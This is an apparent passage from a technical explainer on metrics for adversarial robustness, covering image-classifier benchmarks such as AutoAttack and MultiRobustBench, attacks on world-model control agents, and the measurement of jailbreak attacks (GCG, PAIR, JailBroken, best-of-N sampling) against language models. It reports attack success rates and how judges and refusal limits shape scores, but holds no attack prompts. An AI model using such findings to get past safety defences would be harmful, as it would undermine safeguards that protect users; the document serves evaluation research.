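None of these ratios would reveal the collapse in the earlier five-image example, where both models have an area of 3. The collapse is visible in the curve and can be summarised as the largest loss of accuracy when ε grows by a fixed amount. When ε increases from 2.5 to 3.5, one model loses 20 points and the other loses 100. This measure serves the same purpose as SC within one attack type, and its fixed step avoids dividing by a tiny difference in strength.

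### The limits of a fixed pool

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that DOI depends on the defences in the pool. Their answer is to fix and publish the pool so that everyone measures new defences against the same frontier. A fixed pool has the same drawbacks as CR's fixed reference: a new defence can score above 1, and the frontier will become outdated.

Another limit is the computation needed to build the frontier, which requires running every attack on every reference model in advance. If the results are saved, adding an attack later requires running only the new one.

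The remaining limit is that all the attacks in the pool follow the model's gradients, so they can fail against a defence that hides its gradients or contains parts that have none. Such a defence would seem to fail only under large changes to the image, making its measured distances and its DOI too high. Scionis and colleagues suggest adding attacks that use only the model's outputs, paste patches onto the image, or change its meaningful features. DOI needs only one distance per image, so the formula could stay the same.

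## How the choice of attacks shapes every score

CR, SC and DOI are all computed from measured accuracies, which are too high whenever the attacks miss input changes that would cause misclassification. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested 49 published models with AutoAttack. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

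### How a weak search changes CR

An attack that is weak against a defence but not against the reference inflates CR. If it is weak against both, part of the error cancels. Suppose a defence and its reference both have 85% clean accuracy, and their true robust accuracies are 30% and 50%. A weak attack misses a fifth of the images that a permitted change could flip from correct to incorrect, equal to 11% of all images for the defence and 7% for the reference.

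| Where the search is weak | Defence's measured accuracy | Reference accuracy | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30% | 50% | 60.0 |
| Against the defence only | 41% | 50% | 82.0 |
| Against both | 41% | 57% | 71.9 |
| Against the reference only | 30% | 57% | 52.6 |

A search that is weak against both models still raises the score here, because the defence has more vulnerable images for the search to miss. A search that never succeeded would leave both models at 85% accuracy and give a CR of 100.

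The next table shows real cases from Croce and Hein's results. It compares three defences, by Zhang and Xu, Rice and colleagues, and Wong and colleagues, with Mądry and colleagues' network as the reference. The weaker search is the first of AutoAttack's four attacks and uses the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers.

| Model | Accuracy, first attack only | Accuracy, all four attacks | CR, first attack only | CR, all four attacks |
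|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry (reference) | 44.75% | 44.04% | 100 | 100 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 36.45% | 159.6 | 82.8 |
| Rice | 57.00% | 53.42% | 127.4 | 121.3 |
| Wong | 45.90% | 43.21% | 102.6 | 98.1 |

With the weaker search, Zhang and Xu's defence seems 60% better than the reference, but it is actually 17% worse. The reference's score barely changes. This is probably common, since reference defences use ordinary adversarial training, which standard attacks work well against.

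CR-ind-worst is especially easy to inflate. If a search misses 1.65% of images on a defence's worst attack, and the reference accuracy for that attack is 50%, the misses alone add 3.3 points to the score, as much as the best score on the 2023 leaderboard.

### Why searches fail

One common cause is a vanishing gradient. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost zero, and the computer may round it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its predictions.

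To avoid the problem, Croce and Hein designed a loss that such a constant can't affect:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other output) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the output for the correct label, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest outputs. Multiplying every output by the same constant doesn't change the fraction, because the constant cancels. One CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 81.30% on clean inputs and 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack, but only 41.16% under an attack that used a version of the new loss.

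Faulty or badly configured code is another cause. *AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each out of 100. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, one attack scored 90.9 in its original implementation and about 26 in a popular library. The library restarted the search five times instead of once, which used up the permitted computation before the attack had tried smaller changes. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn against relying on ready-made implementations without checking them.

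### The Attack Optimality Index

The score in that comparison is now called the Attack Optimality Index (AOI). It measures how close an attack comes to the best result from a whole pool of attacks. For each image, the attack frontier takes the smallest damaging change that any attack in the pool found. AOI then compares areas under the robustness curve (AUREC), where a stronger attack leaves a smaller area:

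AOI(a) = (B − AUREC of attack a) / (B − AUREC of the frontier)

B is the model's clean accuracy multiplied by the strength at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. An attack that never succeeds up to that strength leaves an area of B, so it scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1.

Suppose two attacks find these distances on three images that the model classifies correctly:

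| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area up to 5 | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| Attack B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Frontier | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

B is 5 × 100%, or 5, and attack B's distance of 6 counts as 5. Attack B is weaker overall, but adding it to attack A raises the combined AOI from 0.83 to 1 because attack B does better than A on image 1. No single attack in *AttackBench* reached a perfect average score. The best average scores on CIFAR-10 were 98.4 for L0, 93.2 for L1, 92.9 for L2 and 97.6 for L∞.

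AOI can't detect a change that every attack in the pool misses. If all the attacks fail against a defence in the same way, they can all score close to 1 even though the defence's measured accuracy is far too high.

### Choosing attacks under a query budget

Scionis and colleagues used AOI to build combinations of attacks for a fixed amount of computation, measured in queries (forward or backward passes through the network). Each run of an attack can use up to 1,000 queries, and the pool includes extra runs that start from random points or target a particular wrong label.

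Finding the best combination would require checking far too many possibilities, so they use a greedy method:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every possible increase in one attack's budget, in steps of 100 queries, calculate the gain in mean AOI per extra query.
3. Make the increase with the largest gain, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing helps.

For example, the method chooses 100 queries that raise mean AOI by 1 point before 500 queries that raise it by 3. It doesn't guarantee the best combination, but it avoids using many queries on attacks that add little. For L∞ attacks and a budget of 4,000 queries, it allocated 800 to one attack, 800 to a second and 2,400 to a third, most of them for random restarts.

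The combinations were chosen using 17 models and tested on 13 others. Mean AOI differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the choices were not specific to the first 17 models.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack tests one ε at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε per model and joined the results with straight lines to estimate its whole curve. The table compares AutoAttack with their 12,000-query combinations on the 13 held-out models. AutoAttack's averages are calculated from the published values for each model.

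| Norm | Mean AOI, AutoAttack | Mean AOI, new combination | Matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matched or beat it at the standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The clearest improvement is for L2. On one ImageNet model, I3, accuracy at the standard L2 strength fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%, which would lower the model's CR on that attack by 24% if the reference stayed the same. For L∞, AutoAttack was better at the standard ε by an average of 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000.

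The comparison over whole curves somewhat favours the new method because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the combinations, and damaging changes that only AutoAttack finds don't count towards it. Drawing straight lines between ten points can also misstate AutoAttack's area.

The number of queries AutoAttack uses depends on the model, because it stops working on an image once an attack succeeds. At the standard L∞ strength, it used an average of 192 queries for a held-out model with zero robust accuracy and 6,691 for one with 67.8%. The 12,000-query combination uses more queries than any single AutoAttack test in the comparison, but it gives the whole curve.

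### Why more queries can only lower a curve

The combinations keep the smallest damaging change found for each image. Further searching can only replace it with a smaller one, so extra queries either lower the robustness curve or leave it unchanged.

This lets a developer reject a weak defence early. In Scionis and colleagues' example, defence C9's curve under L∞ is already lower after 4,000 queries than C6's is after 12,000. Running another 8,000 queries on C9 can't put it ahead, so the developer can save two-thirds of the queries. If the curves are close or cross, the developer can continue the same run.

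The argument guarantees only the result of that planned comparison. C6's curve is also an upper limit, so a new attack might lower it below C9's, but the gap is so wide that this seems unlikely.

CR behaves the same way if the reference accuracies are fixed, since more searching can only lower the numerator. DOI can rise or fall, because stronger attacks also lower the defence frontier. When the number of queries under L0 increased from 4,000 to 12,000, C9's DOI rose from 60.8 to 64.6, while the DOI of another defence, C15, fell from 60.3 to 56.8.

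### Which attacks go into the set

The choice of attacks would influence the score even if every search were perfect. In MultiRobustBench, the L1, L2 and L∞ types contribute 60 of the 181 equally weighted tests, or 33% of the weight in CR-ind-avg.

Similar types multiply the weight of whatever they have in common. Both JPEG attacks alter the same frequency values, and StAdv and Elastic both move pixels. The nine types could reasonably form five families. Consider two invented defences with these average ratios, multiplied by 100:

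| Family | Number of types | Defence E | Defence F |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 3 | 85 | 65 |
| JPEG | 2 | 80 | 62 |
| Moving pixels | 2 | 35 | 60 |
| ReColor | 1 | 45 | 65 |
| LPIPS | 1 | 60 | 65 |
| Mean over the nine types | | 65.6 | 63.2 |
| Mean over the five families | | 61.0 | 63.4 |

E ranks above F if every attack type has equal weight, but below F if every attack family does. We can't say that either weighting is correct without knowing which attacks a system will face.

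Including very weak attacks raises the average. MultiRobustBench's website also gives results for two kinds of warp and for changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, but Dai and colleagues leave these six out of the ranking because they are much weaker than StAdv and ReColor. If the ranking included them at 20 strengths each, and the leading defence had an average ratio of 0.9 on them, its CR-ind-avg would rise from 67.76 to about 76.6.

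CR-ind-worst is a minimum, so adding an attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and adding an exact duplicate has no effect. Scores from a benchmark with 180 attacks are therefore not comparable with scores from a later version with 200.

### Where each strength range ends

Evenly spaced strengths make the top of each range important. For the three norms, most tests in MultiRobustBench are stronger than the limits that researchers usually use:

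| Attack type | Step between strengths | Usual limit | Strengths within the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 5 of 20 |
| L2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 of 20 |
| L∞ | 0.005 | 0.031 | 6 of 20 |

The other 45 tests make up a quarter of the benchmark. If a defence's ratio is 0.9 for L∞ attacks within the usual limit and 0.3 beyond it, its single-CR for L∞ is 48. If the range ended at 0.05 instead of 0.1, still with 20 evenly spaced strengths, 12 of them would be within the limit and the single-CR would be 66. That change to one attack type would add 2 points to the overall CR-ind-avg, almost as much as the gap between the top two defences.

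The end of the range can matter even more for the minimum. Suppose a defence has these results on Elastic attacks:

| ε | Reference accuracy | Defence's accuracy | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 60% | 75 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 25% | 38 |
| 0.75 | 45% | 5% | 11 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.5% | 1.7 |

If Elastic is a model's weakest attack type, the model's CR-ind-worst could be anything from 75 to 1.7, depending on the maximum strength tested. The strongest attacks should have this much influence only if a person could still recognise the images. Croce and colleagues choose limits for RobustBench at which the correct label should stay the same, and they cite a criticism that an earlier benchmark used excessively large changes. Dai and colleagues describe their attacks as imperceptible, but eight of their 20 L∞ strengths are above 16/255, the point beyond which Bouniot and colleagues considered changes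 visible.

### How MultiRobustBench runs its tests

For L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, Dai and colleagues save time by using only two of AutoAttack's four components. One uses the DLR loss and tries to make the model predict particular wrong labels. The other, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an input. These two usually give nearly the same result as all four. On each of 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, the better of the two came within 2.2 points of the full AutoAttack, and on 21 of them it came within 1 point.

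The exceptions can be serious. For the model that RobustBench eventually lowered to 7.4%, the two components would have given 32.34%, while all four gave 18.50%. The difference came mainly from Square Attack, which tries random changes and doesn't use gradients. A benchmark that leaves out Square Attack also loses the warning AutoAttack now issues when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieve, a sign that those attacks may have failed.

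For each image and attack type, MultiRobustBench uses a binary search over 20 strengths to find the smallest one that fools the model. It tries a middle strength, moves down if the attack succeeds and up if it fails, and repeats. This takes at most five attempts. For 10,000 images and nine attack types, the total is at most 450,000 attempts, compared with 1.8 million if every strength were tested, though an attempt can involve two attacks.

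The shortcut can make a failed search distort the score more. If the attack fails by bad luck at a middle strength, the procedure moves up and never tries the weaker strengths, even if one of them would have worked. The image then counts as correct at every weaker strength.

The benchmark also excludes some defences because standard attacks don't give reliable results on them. A model must have gradients that aren't zero, always give the same output for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. RobustBench has the same rules. The second rule seems useful because AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of all nine randomised defences that Croce and Hein tested, in one case from 47.6% to 9.9%. The rules prevent many inflated scores, but they also exclude any defence that gains real robustness from randomness.

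### Sampling error and the minimum

Because a test set is only a sample of possible images, measured accuracy has sampling error. With the 1,000 images Scionis and colleagues used, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, about three times the error with 10,000 images. Dividing by a small reference accuracy magnifies the error. If a defence has 5% accuracy on 10,000 images and the reference accuracy is 10%, the standard error of 0.22 points becomes 2.2 points of CR, before counting any error in the reference.

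Randomness in the attacks seems to matter less. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on four models and found very similar results. Randomness in training may matter much more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained networks with ten different seeds and found a standard deviation of 28.8% in their certified robustness, with a gap of 83% between the best and worst. Accuracy under attack may vary less, but a leaderboard score for one trained network still doesn't show how well another network trained the same way would do.

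Sampling error affects averages and minimums differently. Random errors in an average tend to offset each other, at least in part, whereas a minimum favours attacks whose measured ratio happens to be too low. Its expected value can therefore never be higher than the true minimum:

1. In any sample, the smallest measured ratio is at most the measured ratio for attack P, whichever attack P is.
2. The expected minimum is therefore at most the expected ratio for P.
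3. This holds for the attack with the lowest true ratio too, so the expected minimum is at most that ratio (treating the reference accuracies as fixed).

Suppose every attack has a true ratio of 0.5, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02:

| Number of attacks | True CR-ind-worst | Expected measured CR-ind-worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50.0 |
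| 10 | 50 | 46.9 |
| 20 | 50 | 46.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 45.0 |

In practice the errors are not independent, because all the attacks use the same test images. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would be half as large.

The bias also depends on the defence. It is almost zero for a defence with a single clear weakness, because chance rarely makes another attack look worse, and larger for one with many almost equally bad results. Suppose ten attacks were equally bad for the leader of the 2023 worst-case leaderboard, with independent errors and reference accuracies of 50%. The expected minimum would be about 0.4 too low, more than the 0.26 gap between first and second place.

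Splitting the test images would show how much this matters. A benchmark could use half of them to find the worst attack and the other half to measure the ratio on that attack. Because the second half isn't used to choose the attack, the expected result can't be below the true minimum, though it may be above it if the first half led to the wrong choice. This result and the ordinary minimum would give a rough range for the true value. MultiRobustBench could calculate both without running more attacks, because its procedure already produces a result for every image.

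## Attack strength in control agents and language models

The metrics so far apply to image classifiers, which label one picture at a time and are either right or wrong. A robot controller acts on a long series of camera images, so the damage from an attack also depends on when it happens. A language model reads text, for which there is no agreed ε. Robustness curves and areas are fairly easy to use for both, but dividing by the performance of the best known defence is much harder.

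### Control agents: ARB4WM

ARB4WM, a benchmark from June 2026, tests agents that plan with a world model, a learned simulation of how their surroundings respond to actions. It covers four agents from the Dreamer family on 20 simulated tasks. Ten are MetaWorld tasks, such as closing a window or pressing a button with a robot arm, scored by success rate. The other ten are DeepMind Control Suite tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, scored by a return of up to 1,000. The attacker alters the camera images within an L∞ limit ε. The benchmark compares random noise with five attacks that target different parts of the agent, such as its choice of action or its estimate of future reward.

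Plotting success rate or return against ε gives a robustness curve, which ARB4WM condenses into an area:

nAUC = (area under the curve) / (range of ε × C)

Suppose an agent's return is 950, 700, 300 and 100 at ε = 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The area is 61, the range is 0.12 and C is 1,000, so nAUC is 0.51.

This score is called "clean-normalized" in the benchmark, but C is the same for every agent (1,000 for the Control Suite and 1 for MetaWorld). Dividing by each agent's own clean score instead can change the ranking. Against one attack on MetaWorld, Dreamer-InfoNCE has an nAUC of 0.656 and R2-Dreamer has 0.651. Dividing by their clean success rates of 1.00 and 0.98 gives 0.656 and 0.664, which puts R2-Dreamer ahead.

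Both versions divide by an agent's own clean score, so they measure how much of its performance the agent keeps, whereas a competitiveness ratio measures how close it comes to the best defence. An agent whose return drops from 500 to 400 keeps 80%, while one that drops from 950 to 570 keeps 60% but still does the task better. Neither percentage shows whether a better defence could have reached 800. Finding that out would require agents trained to resist each attack, and ARB4WM has none. If the best of its four agents were the reference, R2-Dreamer would score 99 on the attack above, despite losing a third of its clean performance.

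The choice of attacks matters here too. The attack on the agent's reward estimates did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and the attack that makes the agent's actions more random did the most in 28. One of the other three attacks did the most damage in each of the remaining 20.

Attack strength depends on timing as well as ε. The next table shows R2-Dreamer's average nAUC on four Control Suite tasks, over the five attacks and random noise, using the same ε values throughout.

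| Images altered | nAUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.581 |
| First half of the episode | 0.749 |
| Every second image | 0.771 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.808 |
| Every fourth image | 0.937 |

Three of these attacks alter half the images, yet their results differ by up to 0.06. Early changes do more harm, probably because the agent bases later decisions on mistaken information about its surroundings. A scale of attack strength for such agents would therefore need more than ε and the number of altered images.

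### The adaptive gap

ARB4WM also tests simple defences that clean up each image before the agent sees it. It scores them by the share of the lost performance they restore:

recovery = (defended score − attacked score) / (clean score − attacked score)

An attacker who doesn't know about the defence prepares changes for the undefended agent, while an adaptive attacker takes the defence into account. The adaptive gap is the average recovery against the first attacker minus that against the second. Suppose an undefended agent's return is 900 without an attack and 300 under attack. If a defence raises the return under attack to 750 against the first attacker and to 420 against the second, it recovers 0.75 and 0.20 of the lost return, so the gap is 0.55.

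A defence with a small gap can still be poor. Across eight tasks, JPEG compression and median filtering restored the most performance against the non-adaptive attacker but had large gaps. Adding random noise had a small gap mainly because it restored little, and it sometimes reduced performance further. The stability constant has the same weakness, since a useless classifier can be perfectly stable.

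Recovery can also take extreme values when an attack is weak, because its denominator is then small. If an attack lowers the return from 900 to 890 and the defence lowers it further to 870, recovery is −2. A few such results could outweigh many ordinary ones in an average over several values of ε.

### Language models: compute as strength

Tests of language models usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Subtracting it from 100% gives the equivalent of robust accuracy. Researchers measure attack strength by the resources the attacker uses rather than by how much the request changes, because a reworded request can differ from the original in every word and still ask for the same thing.

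In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the computation an attack uses, including that of the target model and the program that judges its answers. They plot success rate against average computation per request and report the amount of computation at which the success rate reaches 50%. They tested three attacks with up to ten steps each. From least to most computation, these were JailBroken, PAIR and GCG.

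Models with similar attack success rates can differ in how much computation the attack needs. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, JailBroken's success rate fell only from 99% to 94%, but the computation needed for 50% success rose 2.8-fold, and for GCG it rose 20-fold. Curves of success rate against computation can also cross, as they do for image classifiers. Under PAIR, Qwen3-4B was more robust than its safety-trained version, SafeRL, when the attacker used little computation, but less robust when the attacker used more.

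Their area score, average efficiency, is harder to interpret. The formula divides the area under the curve by the curve's width, which gives an average success rate. But the published values are in risk per trillion operations, so they seem to have also been divided by computation. The width also differs between models, because the attack on each request ends once it succeeds.

### A slope instead of a stability constant

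The closest relative of the stability constant comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They attacked language models of many sizes, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam, and found that success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation κ. They describe the rise with a straight line:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀ κ + b

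Here ρ is the attack success rate and ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success. If the slope a is 1, ten times the computation multiplies the odds by ten. A success rate of 1% then rises to about 9%, and another tenfold increase takes it to about 50%. If a is 0.5, each of those steps takes a hundredfold increase in computation.

Like the stability constant, the slope measures how fast robustness changes with attack strength, but noise affects it less because it is calculated from many points. It also does not depend on the unit of computation. Howe and colleagues divide the attacker's computation by the amount used to pretrain the target, which changes the intercept b but not the slope a.

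The slope doesn't measure how robust a model is, however. If 90% of attacks succeed at every budget, the slope is zero. And because each slope describes one attack, it can't show whether robustness collapses when the attacker switches to another. Howe and colleagues tested this separately and found that training against one attack also protected models against a weaker one, but didn't reliably protect models of any size when the attacker's text moved to the start of the input.

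They also calculated how much computation an attacker needs on the spam task to keep a 2% success rate as the defender does more adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled their computation, the attacker could keep that rate by less than doubling theirs. Larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of training, so the defender could eventually have the advantage if that trend continues.

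Using computation as the strength in the stability constant would cause a new problem, because Dai and colleagues measure strength by how hard an attack is for a specialist to resist, not by how much computation the attacker uses. On the largest Qwen2.5 model in Ehghaghi and colleagues' test, JailBroken reached 50% success with 23 trillion operations, while GCG needed 400 trillion. Two attacks that use the same amount of computation can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to resist, and a large accuracy gap between them would be weak evidence about the model's stability.

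### Attempts as strength

Counting attempts is simpler. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, count a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. For large N, they find

1 − ASR@N ≈ c × N^(−α)

ASR@N is the success rate with N attempts, and c and α are constants for a given attack, model and judge. If α is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the share of requests that the model still resists. A larger α therefore means a faster loss of robustness. (A remark in the paper says the opposite, but the formula is clear.)

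This pattern arises because requests differ in difficulty. If each attempt on one request succeeds with probability θ, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially. With ten attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed if θ = 0.5, but all ten will fail 99% of the time if θ = 0.001. The average over many requests falls more slowly because attempts on the hard requests keep failing. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the power law this way, and reports that the power law fails for a version of Llama 3 8B that has too few very hard requests.

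Attack rankings can depend on the number of attempts, N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the ADV-LLM attack had a higher success rate than the Augmentation attack with a single attempt, but Augmentation had the higher rate by 15 attempts. Between 200 and 1,000 attempts, Augmentation's success rate rose from 83.3% to 92.6% and ADV-LLM's from 66.9% to 75.2%, which implies α values of about 0.51 and 0.18. A defence that looks stronger against Augmentation than against ADV-LLM in a one-attempt test could therefore look weaker against Augmentation in a longer test.

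Testing large N takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues estimate the results from smaller tests. With 100 attempts per request, their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. This makes it practical to estimate a whole curve. However, the method counts all attempts equally, even though a step of one attack can take many times as much compute as a step of another.

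### What a competitiveness ratio would need

No published work appears to compute a competitiveness ratio for language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates two similar ideas, resistance to the worst permitted attack and how little a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. But its worst-case measure is absolute, not divided by the best known result.

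Ehghaghi and colleagues' results allow a rough attempt. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests that each model resisted. The last two columns are new calculations that use the best result among the nine models the researchers attacked directly as the reference. Tulu3 appears at three successive stages of training.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken | Average ratio × 100 | Lowest ratio × 100 |
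|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3, first stage | 69% | 58% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Tulu3, second stage | 48% | 25% | 33% | 59.6 | 43.1 |
| Tulu3, third stage | 46% | 21% | 10% | 41.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 2% | 14% | 41.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, SafeRL | 33% | 25% | 17% | 41.6 | 34.0 |

The last three models have nearly the same average ratio, but PAIR almost always succeeds against Qwen3-4B, and the lowest ratio exposes that weakness. The perfect score in the top row is much less informative. That model set every reference only because the comparison included no stronger defence, and JailBroken still succeeded on half of the requests.

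A proper ratio would need the best known defence for each attack, tested on the same underlying model with the same budget. Leaderboards such as *JailbreakBench* (2024), which records results for pairs of attacks and defences, have the right kind of data, but for models that are now old. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) is a more recent starting point. It compares 15 defences and many combinations of them, and gives attacks of the same kind equal numbers of queries. Its main score is the percentage by which a defence reduces attack success compared with the undefended model. A cut from 80% to 8% and one from 10% to 1% both score 90%, and the score does not show whether another defence does better.

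The reference also needs a limit on refusals. Without one, a program that refuses everything would resist every attack and set every reference to 100%, so dividing by the reference would change nothing. An image classifier gains far less by always giving the same answer.

Luo and Han's results show how the limit could decide which defence becomes the reference. They tested three recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini, which refused none of 250 harmless prompts when undefended:

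| Combination chosen for | Reduction in attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 100.0% | 7.6% |
| Usefulness | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| Low memory use | 90.4% | 1.2% |

The security combination would be the reference if the limit were 10%, but only the low-memory combination would qualify at 5%. These reductions are averages over five attacks, and calculating a competitiveness ratio would require the result for each attack.

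The harmless prompts must include some that resemble harmful ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that look unsafe by 8 and 16 percentage points. Some evaluations omit this control. For example, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) gives no refusal rate on harmless prompts for one of the defences it scores.

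Both halves of the ratio depend on the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that one group of attacks had a mean success rate of 96.0% when a keyword search judged the answers and 2.7% when a language model did. Using the same judge for the defence and the reference is necessary but may not be enough. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge sometimes refused to grade an answer. Counting those answers as safe would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for every defence except the strongest, which blocked nearly everything before the judge saw it. If that strongest safeguard set the reference at 97%, an 8-point error would raise another defence's robust accuracy from 25% to 33%, and its score from 26 to 34.

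Even with a sound reference, the ratio may hide the most important difference between strong defences, which is how many attacks succeed. If the reference resists 97% of attacks and another defence resists 94%, the second scores 96.9, although it lets through twice as many. Luo and Han left the most advanced proprietary models out of their main tests because attacks on them almost never succeeded in pilot runs. For models that robust, comparing attack success rates would be more informative than comparing the shares of attacks they resist.
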